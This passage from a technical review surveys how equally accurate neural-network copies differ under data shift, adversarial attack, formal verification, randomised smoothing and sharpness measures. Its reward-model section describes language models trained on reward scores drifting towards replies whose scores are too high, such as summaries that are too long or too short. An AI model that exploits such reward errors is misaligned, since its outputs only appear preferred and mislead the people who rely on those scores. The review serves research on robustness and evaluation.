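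This weakens the evidence from the retinal photographs. The new camera supplied 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, so noise alone would make the spread about 3.6 times as large. D'Amour and colleagues used a significance test that allows for uncertainty in each measured spread, but it doesn't appear to subtract the noise. The difference in predicted risk is better evidence, although it concerns only one pair of copies. The result for pixelated images is much more secure because, with 50,000 test images, unrelated mistakes could account for a deviation of at most 0.18 points. Correcting for them would leave the 2.4 points almost unchanged.

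Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18 on ImageNet and estimated how much their true accuracy varied on five sources.

| Source of test images | Standard deviation in true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard ImageNet test set | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a re-creation of that set | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 0.257 points |

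The copies are almost equally accurate on the training source but differ more on changed sources, even after the correction, though the differences are still small. Among 50 copies, two would typically differ by more than a point on sketches. The ObjectNet figure is close to the 0.2 points that D'Amour and colleagues measured for ResNet-50, which suggests that the very large spread on pixelated images is specific to that alteration.

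Jordan connects these results to a 2024 theory by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, who showed that a simple linear classifier's results can depend more on its starting weights when the inputs are unlike any in the training data. The two-point example, with its free third weight, is such a case.

Cues that always occur together in training can cause the same problem. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear predictors of eye pressure from genetic data. Many genetic variants form clusters that are nearly always inherited together, and each predictor used a different selection of variants from these clusters. All the predictors performed about equally well on people from the mostly British training population, but their performance varied much more on other people. The rank correlation between their performance in the two groups was 0.135. The researchers chose the variants deliberately, so this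 shows that such predictors exist, but not that ordinary training with different seeds would produce them.

Slightly changing one starting weight can alter a trained network's predictions about as much as changing the seed. Jordan multiplied one starting weight by 1.001 and kept everything else the same. After long training, the networks with and without this change disagreed on 5.14% of the CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 5.19% for networks with different seeds. Fixing the starting weights or the order of the data therefore wouldn't make the outcome less arbitrary.

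### Misleading pairs of sentences

Some of the largest differences between copies of the same model have been found in language models. McCoy, Min and Linzen (*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT, an early language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another. The copies started with the same pretrained weights and differed only in the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. Their accuracies ranged from 83.6% to 84.8% on held-out sentence pairs from MNLI, the dataset used for fine-tuning.

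The researchers then used HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to expose three shortcuts. One is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made of the same words. This often works on ordinary text, but "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor". On pairs where this shortcut gives the wrong answer, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, while guessing would score 50%. On the simplest of these pairs, which only swap the subject and object, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

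This range is far too wide to be test noise, but the copies were reasonably consistent on the other five of HANS's six main categories. Even the best copy got a third of the simple swaps wrong, so underspecification can't be the only problem. The training data seem to push every copy towards the shortcut, while the random seed determines how strongly each one relies on it. According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), copies that mostly avoid the shortcut also lie in a different region of weight space from those that use it.

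D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with a larger version of BERT. They pretrained it five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each pretrained model 20 times. Accuracy on held-out pairs ranged only from 83.4% to 84.4%, and its rank correlation with accuracy on HANS was 0.07. Both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed affected the result. Held-out accuracy predicted somewhat better how well the models handled misspelled sentences, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.43 on two test sets.

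Seeds also affected how strongly the models relied on stereotypes. On a task of working out whom a pronoun refers to, the 100 copies had accuracies between 96.0% and 96.5%. Each copy's associations of occupations with men or women correlated with US employment statistics, but the correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across copies. The test sentences contained enough information to resolve the pronoun without any stereotype.

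Copies of a fine-tuned language model can also differ in accuracy even on the original data source. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. After correction for test noise, the standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.21 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger one. With the larger model, choosing the best of several seeds would bring a real gain in clean accuracy, and anyone comparing copies on shifted data would first have to select equally accurate ones.

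In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on 13 language tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the mean accuracy was 85.05% with a deviation of 0.24 points, yet two copies gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Copies with nearly equal accuracy can therefore make different predictions even on data from the training source. The study doesn't test other sources, and one of its figures is impossible. It reports that two copies are both correct on only 52.33% of examples in a paraphrase task with a mean accuracy of 90.34%, but two copies that are each right about 90% of the time must both be right on at least about 80% of examples.

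### Reward models

A reward model scores a language model's replies by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to train the language model or to choose among its replies. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained the language model T5 with five seeds at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on human preferences for each task, producing 25 reward models per size and task. The largest reward models picked the summary people preferred in 71.4% of cases, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. For replies from an assistant, the figures were 69.2% and 0.6 points.

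The researchers then had a language model write 16 candidate replies and used a reward model to pick the best. Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked different replies more than half the time, at every size. This disagreement isn't strong evidence on its own, because several of the 16 replies could be almost equally good, and a tiny difference in scores would then change the choice.

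Comparing how other reward models scored the winning reply is more informative. Reward models with the same pretraining seed as the one that selected the reply gave it a lower score than that model did, as expected, because the reply was selected for having that model's highest score. Models with a different pretraining seed scored it significantly lower still, and this gap didn't disappear in larger models. Models with the same pretraining seed therefore share errors that models with other seeds don't have, so fine-tuning the same pretrained model many times would miss part of the variation.

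In this experiment, using the reward model changes the data source. Choosing the highest-scoring reply favours replies whose scores are too high, much as an adversary favours inputs that a classifier gets wrong. Training the language model to earn higher scores favours such replies even more. As this training progressed on summaries, the reward models agreed less about which outputs were best, especially when the penalty for moving away from the original language model was small.

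Combining the scores of five reward models improved the results, especially when the five had different pretraining seeds, but it didn't prevent errors that all five shared. Language models trained on the combined scores still wrote summaries that were too long when the goal was quality and too short when the goal was factual accuracy. Crawford and colleagues found a similar mix of individual quirks and shared weaknesses when they attacked CIFAR-10 networks.

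### Shifts on which clean accuracy is a good guide

Other studies found that a model's accuracy on a new source closely follows its accuracy on the training source. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) evaluated more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted the two accuracies against each other and rescaled both axes with the probit function, which converts an accuracy into the number of standard deviations from the mean below which that proportion of a normal distribution lies. For many new sources, the models then lay almost exactly on a straight line.

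For models trained on CIFAR-10, the line explained 99.7% of the variation on a re-created test set and 99.0% on images with artificial fog. It explained 99.6% on a re-creation of the ImageNet test set and 98.4% on satellite photographs from later years, where each model was scored on its worst region. Changing the architecture, training time or amount of training data moved a model along the line but not away from it.

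Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to detect tumours, was a clear exception. Models with 95% clean accuracy had accuracies from about 50% to 95% on images from a new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs didn't remove this variation, so it can't all come from the random seed. CIFAR-10 images with random noise added equally to every pixel were another clear exception, as the line explained only 44% of the variation.

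Accuracy on adversarial inputs doesn't follow the line either. Miller and colleagues point out that ordinary training usually produces networks with little or no adversarial robustness, while several special training methods produce considerable robustness, as in the comparison by Yang and colleagues.

Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, found that realistic shifts, such as new hospitals, cameras or users, added little variation in performance between training runs on most of ten datasets. Excluding two datasets scored on small subgroups, they report an average standard deviation of 2.6 points on shifted data and 2.0 on unshifted data, although the results in their table give about 2.2 and 2.1. They suggest the difference may be small because their training data came from several sources and because they used a separate shifted dataset to choose training settings and decide when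 to stop training. Both would help rule out models that rely on cues specific to one source.

This is useful evidence that underspecification needn't cause large differences in practice, but the experiment wasn't designed to hold clean accuracy fixed. Some results come from only three runs, too few to measure a standard deviation well. On Camelyon17, accuracy varied by 5.2 points even on the hospitals in the training data, so the 6.4-point variation on the new hospital is little evidence of how equally accurate models would differ.

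CivilComments, a dataset for recognising abusive online comments, is one of the two left out of the average, and it does show a large difference. Overall accuracy was 92.2% with a deviation of 0.1 points, while accuracy on the worst demographic subgroup was 56.0% with a deviation of 3.6 points. Koh and colleagues attribute this to the smaller size of the subgroup. But if the mistakes were unrelated to each other, a deviation of 3.6 points would require a subgroup of fewer than about 200 comments, which seems unlikely in a dataset of 448,000.

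### How both findings can hold

Part of the answer is that differences between equally accurate copies can be small compared with those among models of very different quality, so a line can still explain nearly all the variation. For example, if accuracy on the new source had a standard deviation of 15 points across all the models, and a standard deviation of one point around the line, the line would still explain 99.6% of the variation. The differences of a few tenths of a point that Jordan measured on sketches and on ObjectNet would be invisible on a plot of all these models.

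The kind of shift matters too, and a simple model from Miller and colleagues shows why. Suppose the two classes have means μ and −μ, with normal noise of standard deviation σ in each of d directions. The shift changes the first mean to αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a direction of length 1, changes the second to its opposite, and multiplies the noise by γ. For a linear classifier with weights w,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(clean accuracy) + (β/(γσ)) cos(w, Δ)

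where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function and cos(w, Δ) is the cosine of the angle between w and Δ. The first term is the same for all classifiers with equal clean accuracy, so they can differ only in the second.

If the direction of the shift is unrelated to the classifier, the cosine is typically about 1/√d in size, or 0.01 with 10,000 dimensions. With α = γ = 1, β = 2σ and 95% clean accuracy, a random shift then changes accuracy by about 0.2 points. An adversary who knows w can choose the direction opposite to w, which makes the cosine −1, and a shift of the same size then cuts accuracy to 36%. Another classifier with 95% clean accuracy would lose accuracy under this shift only to the extent that its weights point in a similar direction to w.

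A shift in the data can be related to the classifier even without an adversary. HANS uses sentence pairs chosen to defeat shortcuts that models were expected to learn, and a reward model's own scores determine which replies it has to judge well. Equally accurate copies of a model rely on the targeted cue to different degrees, so they diverge when the data shifts.

Random noise can have a similar effect because real images vary much more in some directions than in others. Equal noise on every pixel adds variation in directions where the training images have almost none. Training therefore does little to restrict the weights in those directions, as with the third coordinate in the two-point example. Miller and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the noise the same pattern of variation as the CIFAR-10 images. The line then explained 93% of the variation between models instead of 44%.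 This fits the gaps that Ma and colleagues found between optimisers on noisy images.

D'Amour and colleagues studied networks with a random, untrained first layer. Two such networks with different random weights have practically the same error on data from the training source. But a small change designed to target one of them, when added to every input, can roughly triple its squared error and barely affect the other network. By contrast, Vardi and colleagues studied networks whose first layer is also trained, and proved that one change fools every network that training could reach. In their setting, training on the data moves the hidden units of every network in related directions. Whether networks share a weakness therefore depends on how much of the network the data determine.

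### Does one shifted test predict another?

A copy that does well on one changed source may not do well on another. Jordan compared the accuracies of the 1,000 ImageNet networks on every pair of the five sources. Accuracy on one source explained less than 1% of the variation in accuracy on the other for every pair except ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which both contain many drawings. For that pair, it explained 14%. D'Amour and colleagues also found mostly weak correlations between stress tests for their 100 text models. Choosing the seed that does best on one stress test is therefore unlikely to protect a model against other kinds of shift.

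Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, examined the same question in newer language models with up to 32 billion parameters. They fine-tuned OPT and OLMo2 models to judge pairs of sentences and, during training, repeatedly tested them on seven other collections, including HANS. At each test, they used accuracy on the training source to predict accuracy on each of the other collections. They then checked whether a model that did better than predicted on one collection also did so on another.

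The correlations followed no general pattern. For the same two collections, scores could be positively correlated in one model and negatively correlated in another, and the correlation didn't get stronger in larger models. However, the study compared stages of training in three runs per model, not many finished copies with equal accuracy. Each run used at most 128 training examples, and several models scored close to chance on some of the collections. The correlations could be weak or inconsistent simply because the models had learned little that applied to those collections.

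## Can attacks and formal verification tell the boundaries apart?

Attacks and formal proofs can tell a robust boundary from a fragile one, at least near the inputs tested and for a stated kind of change. Testing on data from a different source reveals a fragile boundary only if the new data happens to alter a cue the boundary depends on. Attacks and proofs measure more directly how much an input must change before its label does. A successful attack shows that the boundary is close to the input, and a proof can rule this out. Random noise is the simplest test, but it misses most of the fragility of classifiers with many input dimensions.

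### Why random noise misses a nearby boundary

To cross a flat boundary at distance ε, an input has to move by ε perpendicular to the boundary. A random step of length r in n dimensions typically moves it only about r/√n in that direction. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a random step of length ε typically covers about 1/55 of the distance to the boundary.

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, prove that a random point within distance δ of the input lies across a flat boundary with a probability of at most

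½ (1 − ε²/δ²)^(n/2)

Suppose two linear classifiers are equally accurate on CIFAR-10 images, but the first has its boundary at a distance of 1 from a particular image and the second at 0.1. A random step of length up to 1 from that image has at most a one in ten million chance of crossing the second boundary. A million such steps would probably reveal no difference between the classifiers, but a single step of just over 0.1 in the right direction changes the second classifier's prediction.

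The same researchers trained small networks to separate pairs of image classes. They found an adversarial change for as many images as they could, then tried 2,000 random changes to each of those images. On CIFAR-10, the median clean accuracy was 95.8%, and 90.0% of test images had an adversarial change. Random changes up to twice as long as the adversarial change fooled the network on 0.17% of those images, rising to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 40.6% at up to ten times. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, whose images have about 150,000 numbers, the share was 2.5% even at ten times the length.

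The CIFAR-10 figures are still far higher than the formula predicts. If the boundary were flat, a random change five times as long as the adversarial one would cross it with a probability below 10⁻²⁷. Either the real boundaries curve towards the images in many directions, or the attack often missed a shorter adversarial change.

The noise test does work when inputs lie almost exactly on the boundary, as they do in Bastounis and colleagues' fragile network. But a classifier that leaves even a small gap around its data can pass the test and still be easy to attack. In Sutton and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, adding noise during training lowered accuracy a lot and hardly reduced the share of images with an adversarial change.

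### Searching for the highest loss

A gradient-based attack keeps the trained weights fixed and changes the input to raise the loss. It calculates the derivative of the loss with respect to each input coordinate, takes a step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the input back within the perturbation limit if necessary, and repeats. For a linear classifier, the first step points straight at the boundary. For a neural network, the search can stall at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though an adversarial input exists elsewhere within the limit. A failed attack therefore doesn't prove that there is no adversarial input.

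Researchers usually test image classifiers with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein introduced in 2020. An image counts as robust only if all four fail:

- One attack follows the gradient of the usual training loss and adjusts its own step size.
- Another does the same with a loss based on a ratio of differences between class scores.
- FAB looks for the shortest change that crosses the boundary, instead of the highest loss within a limit.
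- Square makes random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

More computation adds little to this set, but a different search strategy can add more. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) used a longer version of AutoAttack that took more than five times as much computation, and the success rate rose by only 0.08%. Some of AutoAttack's searches aim at the nine wrong classes that the network ranks highest. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) chose the nine classes by another rule and broke more images than AutoAttack on every robust model tested. So an AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a later attack may lower that bound.

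### Masked gradients

An attack can fail even when the boundary is close, because the gradient is useless. Researchers call this gradient masking. Multiplying the weights of the classifier (5, 0, 500) from the two-point example by 100 leaves the boundary about 0.01 from the + point but raises the score there from 5 to 500. The derivative of the logistic loss with respect to the score u is −1/(1 + e^u), or about −10⁻²¹⁷ at u = 500. 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, so the attack doesn't move the point and the classifier looks robust. A loss based on a ratio of score differences avoids this problem, because multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged.

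Gradients also fail when a classifier's calculation contains a jump. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) describes a classifier that picks the most likely class for each image in a batch, uses those picks to help calculate a centre for each class, and then assigns each image to the nearest centre. Picking a class is a jump, so its derivative gives an attack no direction. The researchers therefore attacked two smoother stand-ins, tested the resulting images on the real classifier, and also ran the Square attack. For the strongest network they modified, the classifier raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 74.1% to 76.4% but lowered clean accuracy from 93.7% to 91.9%. The credibility of the gain depends on the stand-ins, because a better one might make the attack stronger.

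A few checks can expose masking. Gradients give an attack extra information, so an attack without them should normally do worse. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found the reverse for two defences, which indicates that their gradients were masked. Accuracy should also fall to zero as the perturbation limit grows, because a large enough change can turn any image into one of another class. *Auto-ART* (2026) detected masking automatically in 11 of 12 known cases. With so few cases, the true detection rate could be between 64% and 100%.

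Relying on a gradient-free attack alone can be just as misleading. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) tested two face-recognition networks with the same architecture. One used ordinary training and had 95.8% clean accuracy, and the other used a privacy defence and had 95.0%. Under the gradient-free Square attack alone, their accuracies were 0.2% and 88.8%, so the second network looked far more robust. But a gradient-based attack reduced its accuracy to 0.9%, and the full set of attacks reduced both networks to zero, which means both boundaries ran within the perturbation limit of every image tested.

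### Equal clean accuracy under attack

A strong attack can also hide a real difference, because two networks that both score zero may have boundaries at different distances. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports that AutoAttack reduces nearly all models without special robustness to below 10% accuracy, and therefore uses a weaker attack for its comparison. Using a smaller perturbation limit is usually better, because a weaker attack may favour networks that are merely hard to attack. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) tests each model at limits of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255.

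The standard limits do reveal differences among models trained to be robust. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) includes results for ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images, with a limit of 4/255 under the maximum norm. The table shows five models with nearly equal clean accuracy.

| Architecture | Clean accuracy | Gradient attack, 100 steps | AutoAttack |
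|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | 75.3% | 42.3% | 38.8% |
| XCiT-S12 | 74.5% | 46.0% | 43.1% |
| XCiT-M12 | 75.3% | 50.1% | 47.0% |
| XCiT-L12 | 75.8% | 52.1% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 75.0% | 56.1% | 53.6% |

With 1,000 images, chance could explain a difference of two or three points, but not the 15-point gap between the first and last models. The models differ in both architecture and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the gap. It still shows that AutoAttack can separate classifiers that a clean test set cannot.

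Using only the simpler attack can change how models rank. A wide ResNet with 69.6% clean accuracy scored 2.4 points higher than XCiT-S12 under the 100-step attack but 0.7 points lower under AutoAttack. The 100-step attack alone would have suggested that the ResNet was clearly more robust, but the difference under AutoAttack is too small to show which model is.

### The best robust image models

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare published models on equal terms. Developers could tune a defence to resist AutoAttack without making it robust, so the site also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for one particular model. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 robust models in four of its rankings in July 2026. The newest dated from 2024. These were the most robust models:

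| Images | Perturbation limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255, maximum norm | 93.6% | 75.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, Euclidean norm | 95.5% | 87.3% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255, maximum norm | 75.1% | 44.8% | 96.1% |
| ImageNet | 4/255, maximum norm | 78.8% | 62.1% | 91.0% |

All four use MeanSparse, a method that resets a network's internal features to their average when they are already close to it. Small changes to those features then have no effect, which could mask gradients, so *MeanSparse* (2024) includes an adaptive attack that accounts for the resets. On a small CIFAR-10 network, robust accuracy was 51.6% without the method and 53.6% or 55.3% with it, depending on the setting, under the most damaging attack tried. Most of the robustness in the table therefore probably comes from the adversarially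 trained networks that MeanSparse was added to.

The last column overstates how much robustness reduces accuracy, since the best ordinary models often have better architectures. Bunzel also compared 184 of the robust models with ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. The average gap in clean accuracy was between 3.5 and 17.5 points, depending on the ranking, and only two robust models matched or beat their ordinary counterparts. Most of the published robust models are therefore too inaccurate to belong to the same near-optimal set as good ordinary models. Robust models that belong to this set may still exist, but current training methods rarely find one at these limits.

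### Proving that no change works

A verifier has to consider every input within the perturbation limit, not only those that an attack tries. In *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025), the verifier checks that the correct class scores higher than every other class for all of these inputs. It calculates a lower bound on the smallest difference between the correct class's score and any other class's score. If the bound is positive, no adversarial input exists within the limit.

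A network with one input shows how this works. Suppose the input x is 0 and the adversary may move it anywhere between −1 and 1. Two hidden units output ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and the correct class leads by

1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Each unit's output is between 0 and 1, so treating the units separately gives a lower bound of 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5, which proves nothing. But the two units cannot both output 1, because they respond to the same x in opposite ways.

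A verifier can take this into account by bounding each unit with a straight line instead of a constant. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (1 + x)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. The two bounds add up to 1 for every x, so the lead is at least 0.5 and the label cannot change. Carrying such lines from layer to layer is called bound propagation.

Splitting the problem into cases also works here. If x is positive, the second unit outputs zero, and if x is negative, the first does. The lead is at least 0.5 in both cases. Branch and bound repeats this process, splitting any case whose bound is still too loose.

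The verifier α,β-CROWN combines bound propagation on a graphics processor with branch and bound, which splits the problem into smaller cases. According to Le and Cao, it won the yearly competition for neural network verifiers from 2021 to 2025. But each split can double the number of cases, so 30 splits can produce about a billion. *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) notes that a complete verifier, which always reaches an answer if it runs long enough, has a worst-case running time that grows exponentially with the size of the network.

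Proofs can also fail because computers round numbers, and a verifier may round them differently from the network. Le and Cao cite a benchmark designed to expose this problem, on which 3% of verifiers' verdicts were wrong.

Attacks and proofs together place the true robust accuracy within an interval. If attacks leave 70% of inputs correctly classified and proofs show that 62% are robust, the true figure is between 62% and 70%. A second network with an interval from 45% to 58% must be less robust on those inputs if the proofs are sound. If its interval ran from 45% to 66%, the two intervals would overlap, and either network could be more robust.

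### Adding noise on purpose

Randomised smoothing gives guarantees for networks that are too large for a verifier. It builds a new classifier that adds normally distributed noise to the input many times and returns the label that the original network gives most often. If the noise has standard deviation σ in each coordinate and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no Euclidean change shorter than

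σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the new classifier's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is again the probit function. For a flat boundary at distance m, the noise stays on the correct side with probability Φ(m/σ), so the formula returns exactly m. For any other boundary, it gives a distance that is guaranteed to be safe.

The probability p has to be estimated from samples. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, p is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which guarantees a distance of 2.46σ. With 100,000 copies, which take a hundred times as much computation, the guaranteed distance increases by about half, to 3.81σ.

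Sutton and colleagues argue that methods based on noise need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. This is true when the whole noise vector is only a few times as long as the distance to the boundary, but smoothing uses much longer noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 14. It would carry the image across a flat boundary at distance 0.1 about a third of the time, so a handful of samples would be enough to show that the boundary is close. The main drawback of smoothing is that the network has to recognise very noisy images, which generally lowers accuracy.

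The main limitation for comparing two existing boundaries is that the guarantee applies to the smoothed classifier. Suppose two networks are identical except that one has a thin spike in its boundary that almost touches an image. Random noise hardly ever lands in the spike, so the smoothed versions of the two networks give nearly the same answers and guarantees. An adversary could still use the spike to attack the original network.

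### Measuring the limit for each input

A test at one perturbation limit records only whether each input passes, so two networks can have equal robust accuracy at that limit and differ at others. Suppose five images keep their labels in network A up to limits of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07, and in network B up to 0.005, 0.01, 0.05, 0.12 and 0.20. At a limit of 0.04, three images keep their labels in each network, but at 0.10, none do in A and two do in B.

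| Perturbation limit | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 100% | 60% |
| 0.04 | 60% | 60% |
| 0.10 | 0% | 40% |

At 0.04, the networks look equally robust. Network A is the better choice against very small changes and network B against large ones.

Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, compare networks by the full distribution of these limits. For each correctly classified input, they look for the largest limit at which a verifier can prove the label holds. They use a form of binary search, which rules out part of the remaining range after each proof or counterexample and took about 12 attempted proofs per image with 200 candidate limits.

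They applied the method to 12 small MNIST networks and found that the ranking changed with the limit. At a limit of 0.012, one network had a robust accuracy of 100% and another 93%, counting only images that each network classified correctly before any perturbation. At 0.04, the figures were 49% and 66%. However, the two networks' accuracies on unperturbed images were 99.6% and 94.1%, so an ordinary test would already have told them apart.

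A closer pair of networks had clean accuracies of 99.6% and 99.0%. The average proved limit on test images was 0.038 for the first network and 0.067 for the second, a large difference for boundaries with such similar accuracy. The lowest limit did not consistently favor either network. Among the training images it was 0.013 for the first and 0.001 for the second, but among the test images it was 0.005 and 0.011. With only about 100 images in each set, the average is much more reliable than the minimum for comparing the networks.

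Three copies of a larger MNIST network are an even better test because they share an architecture and differ mainly in how they were trained. The last column gives the average gap between the proved limit and the smallest limit at which Bosman and colleagues found an adversarial input.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Average limit proved | Average limit with a known adversarial input |
|---|---|---|---|
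| Ordinary | 98.6% | 0.127 | 0.143 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.1 | 99.1% | 0.133 | 0.186 |
| Adversarial, limit 0.3 | 98.8% | 0.288 | 0.324 |

The third network is more robust than the first, since the average limit proved for it is twice the average at which the first is known to fail. The second can't be ranked against the first because their intervals overlap. The averages also leave out 16 of the second network's images, for which the verifier returned no answer.

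Networks can have similar distributions of proved limits and still be fragile on different images. Two of the 12 small networks had clean accuracies of 95.6% and 94.1% and average proved limits of 0.067 and 0.068, but the rank correlation between their limits on individual test images was only 0.26. The average correlation across all pairs of the 12 networks was 0.39. Comparing limits image by image shows differences that summaries of robustness would miss.

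The method takes a lot of computing time even for small networks. Testing about 200 images on each of the 12 networks took more than 8,000 processor hours. On CIFAR-10, the verifier couldn't reach a result at any limit for 19% to 30% of the test images with ordinary networks, and for 47% to 62% with adversarially trained ones. A low share of proofs therefore doesn't by itself show that a network is fragile.

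Bosman and colleagues found no significant difference between the distributions for training and test images, which suggests that a sample can describe how a network behaves on similar data. But the sample can't rule out rare fragile inputs, as Bastounis and colleagues' theorem on finite datasets shows.

### When the input is text

For text, no simple distance separates harmless edits from those that change the meaning. Replacing "good" with "bad" in a film review changes one word and reverses the correct label, while replacing ten words with close synonyms may leave it unchanged. A tester therefore has to specify which edits to allow, such as misspellings, substitutions from a list of synonyms, or paraphrases that people judge equivalent. This choice plays the same role as the choice of norm for images, and changing it can reverse which of two classifiers is more robust.

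The search also differs for text, because an attack can change a pixel slightly but has to replace a whole word. Gradients can help choose which word to replace, but the attack then has to test complete substitutions. If each of 20 words has five permitted alternatives, there are 6²⁰, or about 3.7 × 10¹⁵, possible sentences. People may also have to check the successful attacks, because a supposed synonym can alter the meaning in context. Without that check, a classifier could lose robust accuracy for correctly changing its prediction when the meaning has changed.

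Verifiers for images face a similar problem when the adversary may change a few pixels by any amount. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 80 million possible sets of three pixels and 2.4 trillion sets of five. *FocusBranch* (2026) bounds many sets together and splits a group only when its bound is too loose. With a time limit of 30 minutes for most networks, it settled 99.8% of cases with three pixels and 86.6% with five.

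A verifier for text can likewise group the permitted substitutions. Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so the verifier can draw a box around the numbers for a word and its alternatives and try to prove that the label stays the same throughout the box. Most points in the box don't correspond to any word, however, so the proof can fail because of a point that no sentence could produce. A successful proof covers every combination of the listed substitutions, but it doesn't cover a paraphrase outside the list.

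## Does the flatness or volume of a solution predict its robustness?

Attacks and proofs examine a network one input at a time. Measuring a property of the weights might be quicker, and researchers have proposed two such properties, flatness and volume. Neither is yet a reliable test of robustness. A solution is flat, or has low sharpness, if the loss rises slowly when the weights change slightly. The flatness of the ordinary loss can change enormously without moving the decision boundary. Among adversarially trained networks, however, the flatness of the loss on attacked inputs correlates with robustness. The evidence on volume concerns accuracy on ordinary test inputs rather than robustness.

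### Measuring sharpness

Most measures of sharpness start from the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to each pair of weights. Near a minimum, changing the weights by a small amount Δ raises the loss by about ½ΔᵀHΔ. For changes of a fixed size, the largest rise is proportional to the largest eigenvalue of H, and the average rise over random directions is proportional to the trace of H, the sum of its diagonal entries.

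As Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis explain in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025), Laurent Dinh and colleagues showed in 2017 that such measures can change while the function stays the same. Take a network with one input and one hidden unit, whose score is v·ReLU(wx). At x = 1, the trace is

ℓ″ (w² + v²)

where ℓ″ is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the score. With w = v = 2, the score is 4 and the trace of the logistic loss is 0.14. With w = 20 and v = 0.2, the score is the same for every x, but the trace is 7.1. The second network looks 50 times as sharp and computes exactly the same function.

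Large networks behave the same way. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) rescaled an adversarially trained network without affecting its robustness. Scaling the weights up reduced the largest eigenvalue from 1,990 to 505, while scaling them down instead raised it to 7,936.

One remedy is to judge each change relative to the size of the weights. Relative sharpness does this by multiplying the trace by the squared length of the weights, usually in the last layer only:

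κ = ‖w‖² Tr(H)

In the two-point example, the classifiers (5, 0, 0), (0, 50, 0) and (5, 0, 500) have the same loss and the same Hessian, because the Hessian depends only on the score and the training inputs. Their plain sharpness is therefore identical, although their margins are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Their relative sharpness is about 0.17, 17 and 1,700, which correctly orders them from most to least robust. For linear classifiers with the same loss on each point, relative sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of the Euclidean margin.

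This works only when the classifiers have equal loss. Multiplying (5, 0, 500) by 4 doesn't move its boundary, but its relative sharpness drops from 1,700 to 0.008 because the score rises from 5 to 20, where the logistic loss is almost level. The scaled classifier then looks 20 times as flat as (5, 0, 0), although its margin is 0.01 and that of (5, 0, 0) is 1.

### Flat because confident

Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, found the same effect in deep networks. They treat a network as a feature extractor, which turns an input into a list of numbers φ, followed by a last layer with weights w, which turns φ into class probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. At a single input, the relative sharpness of the last layer is

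κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σⱼ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

The sum measures how unsure the network is. With two classes, it is 0.5 when the network gives each class a probability of 50%, and 0.002 when it gives one class 99.9%. A network can therefore be flat at an input because it is confident, whether or not it is right.

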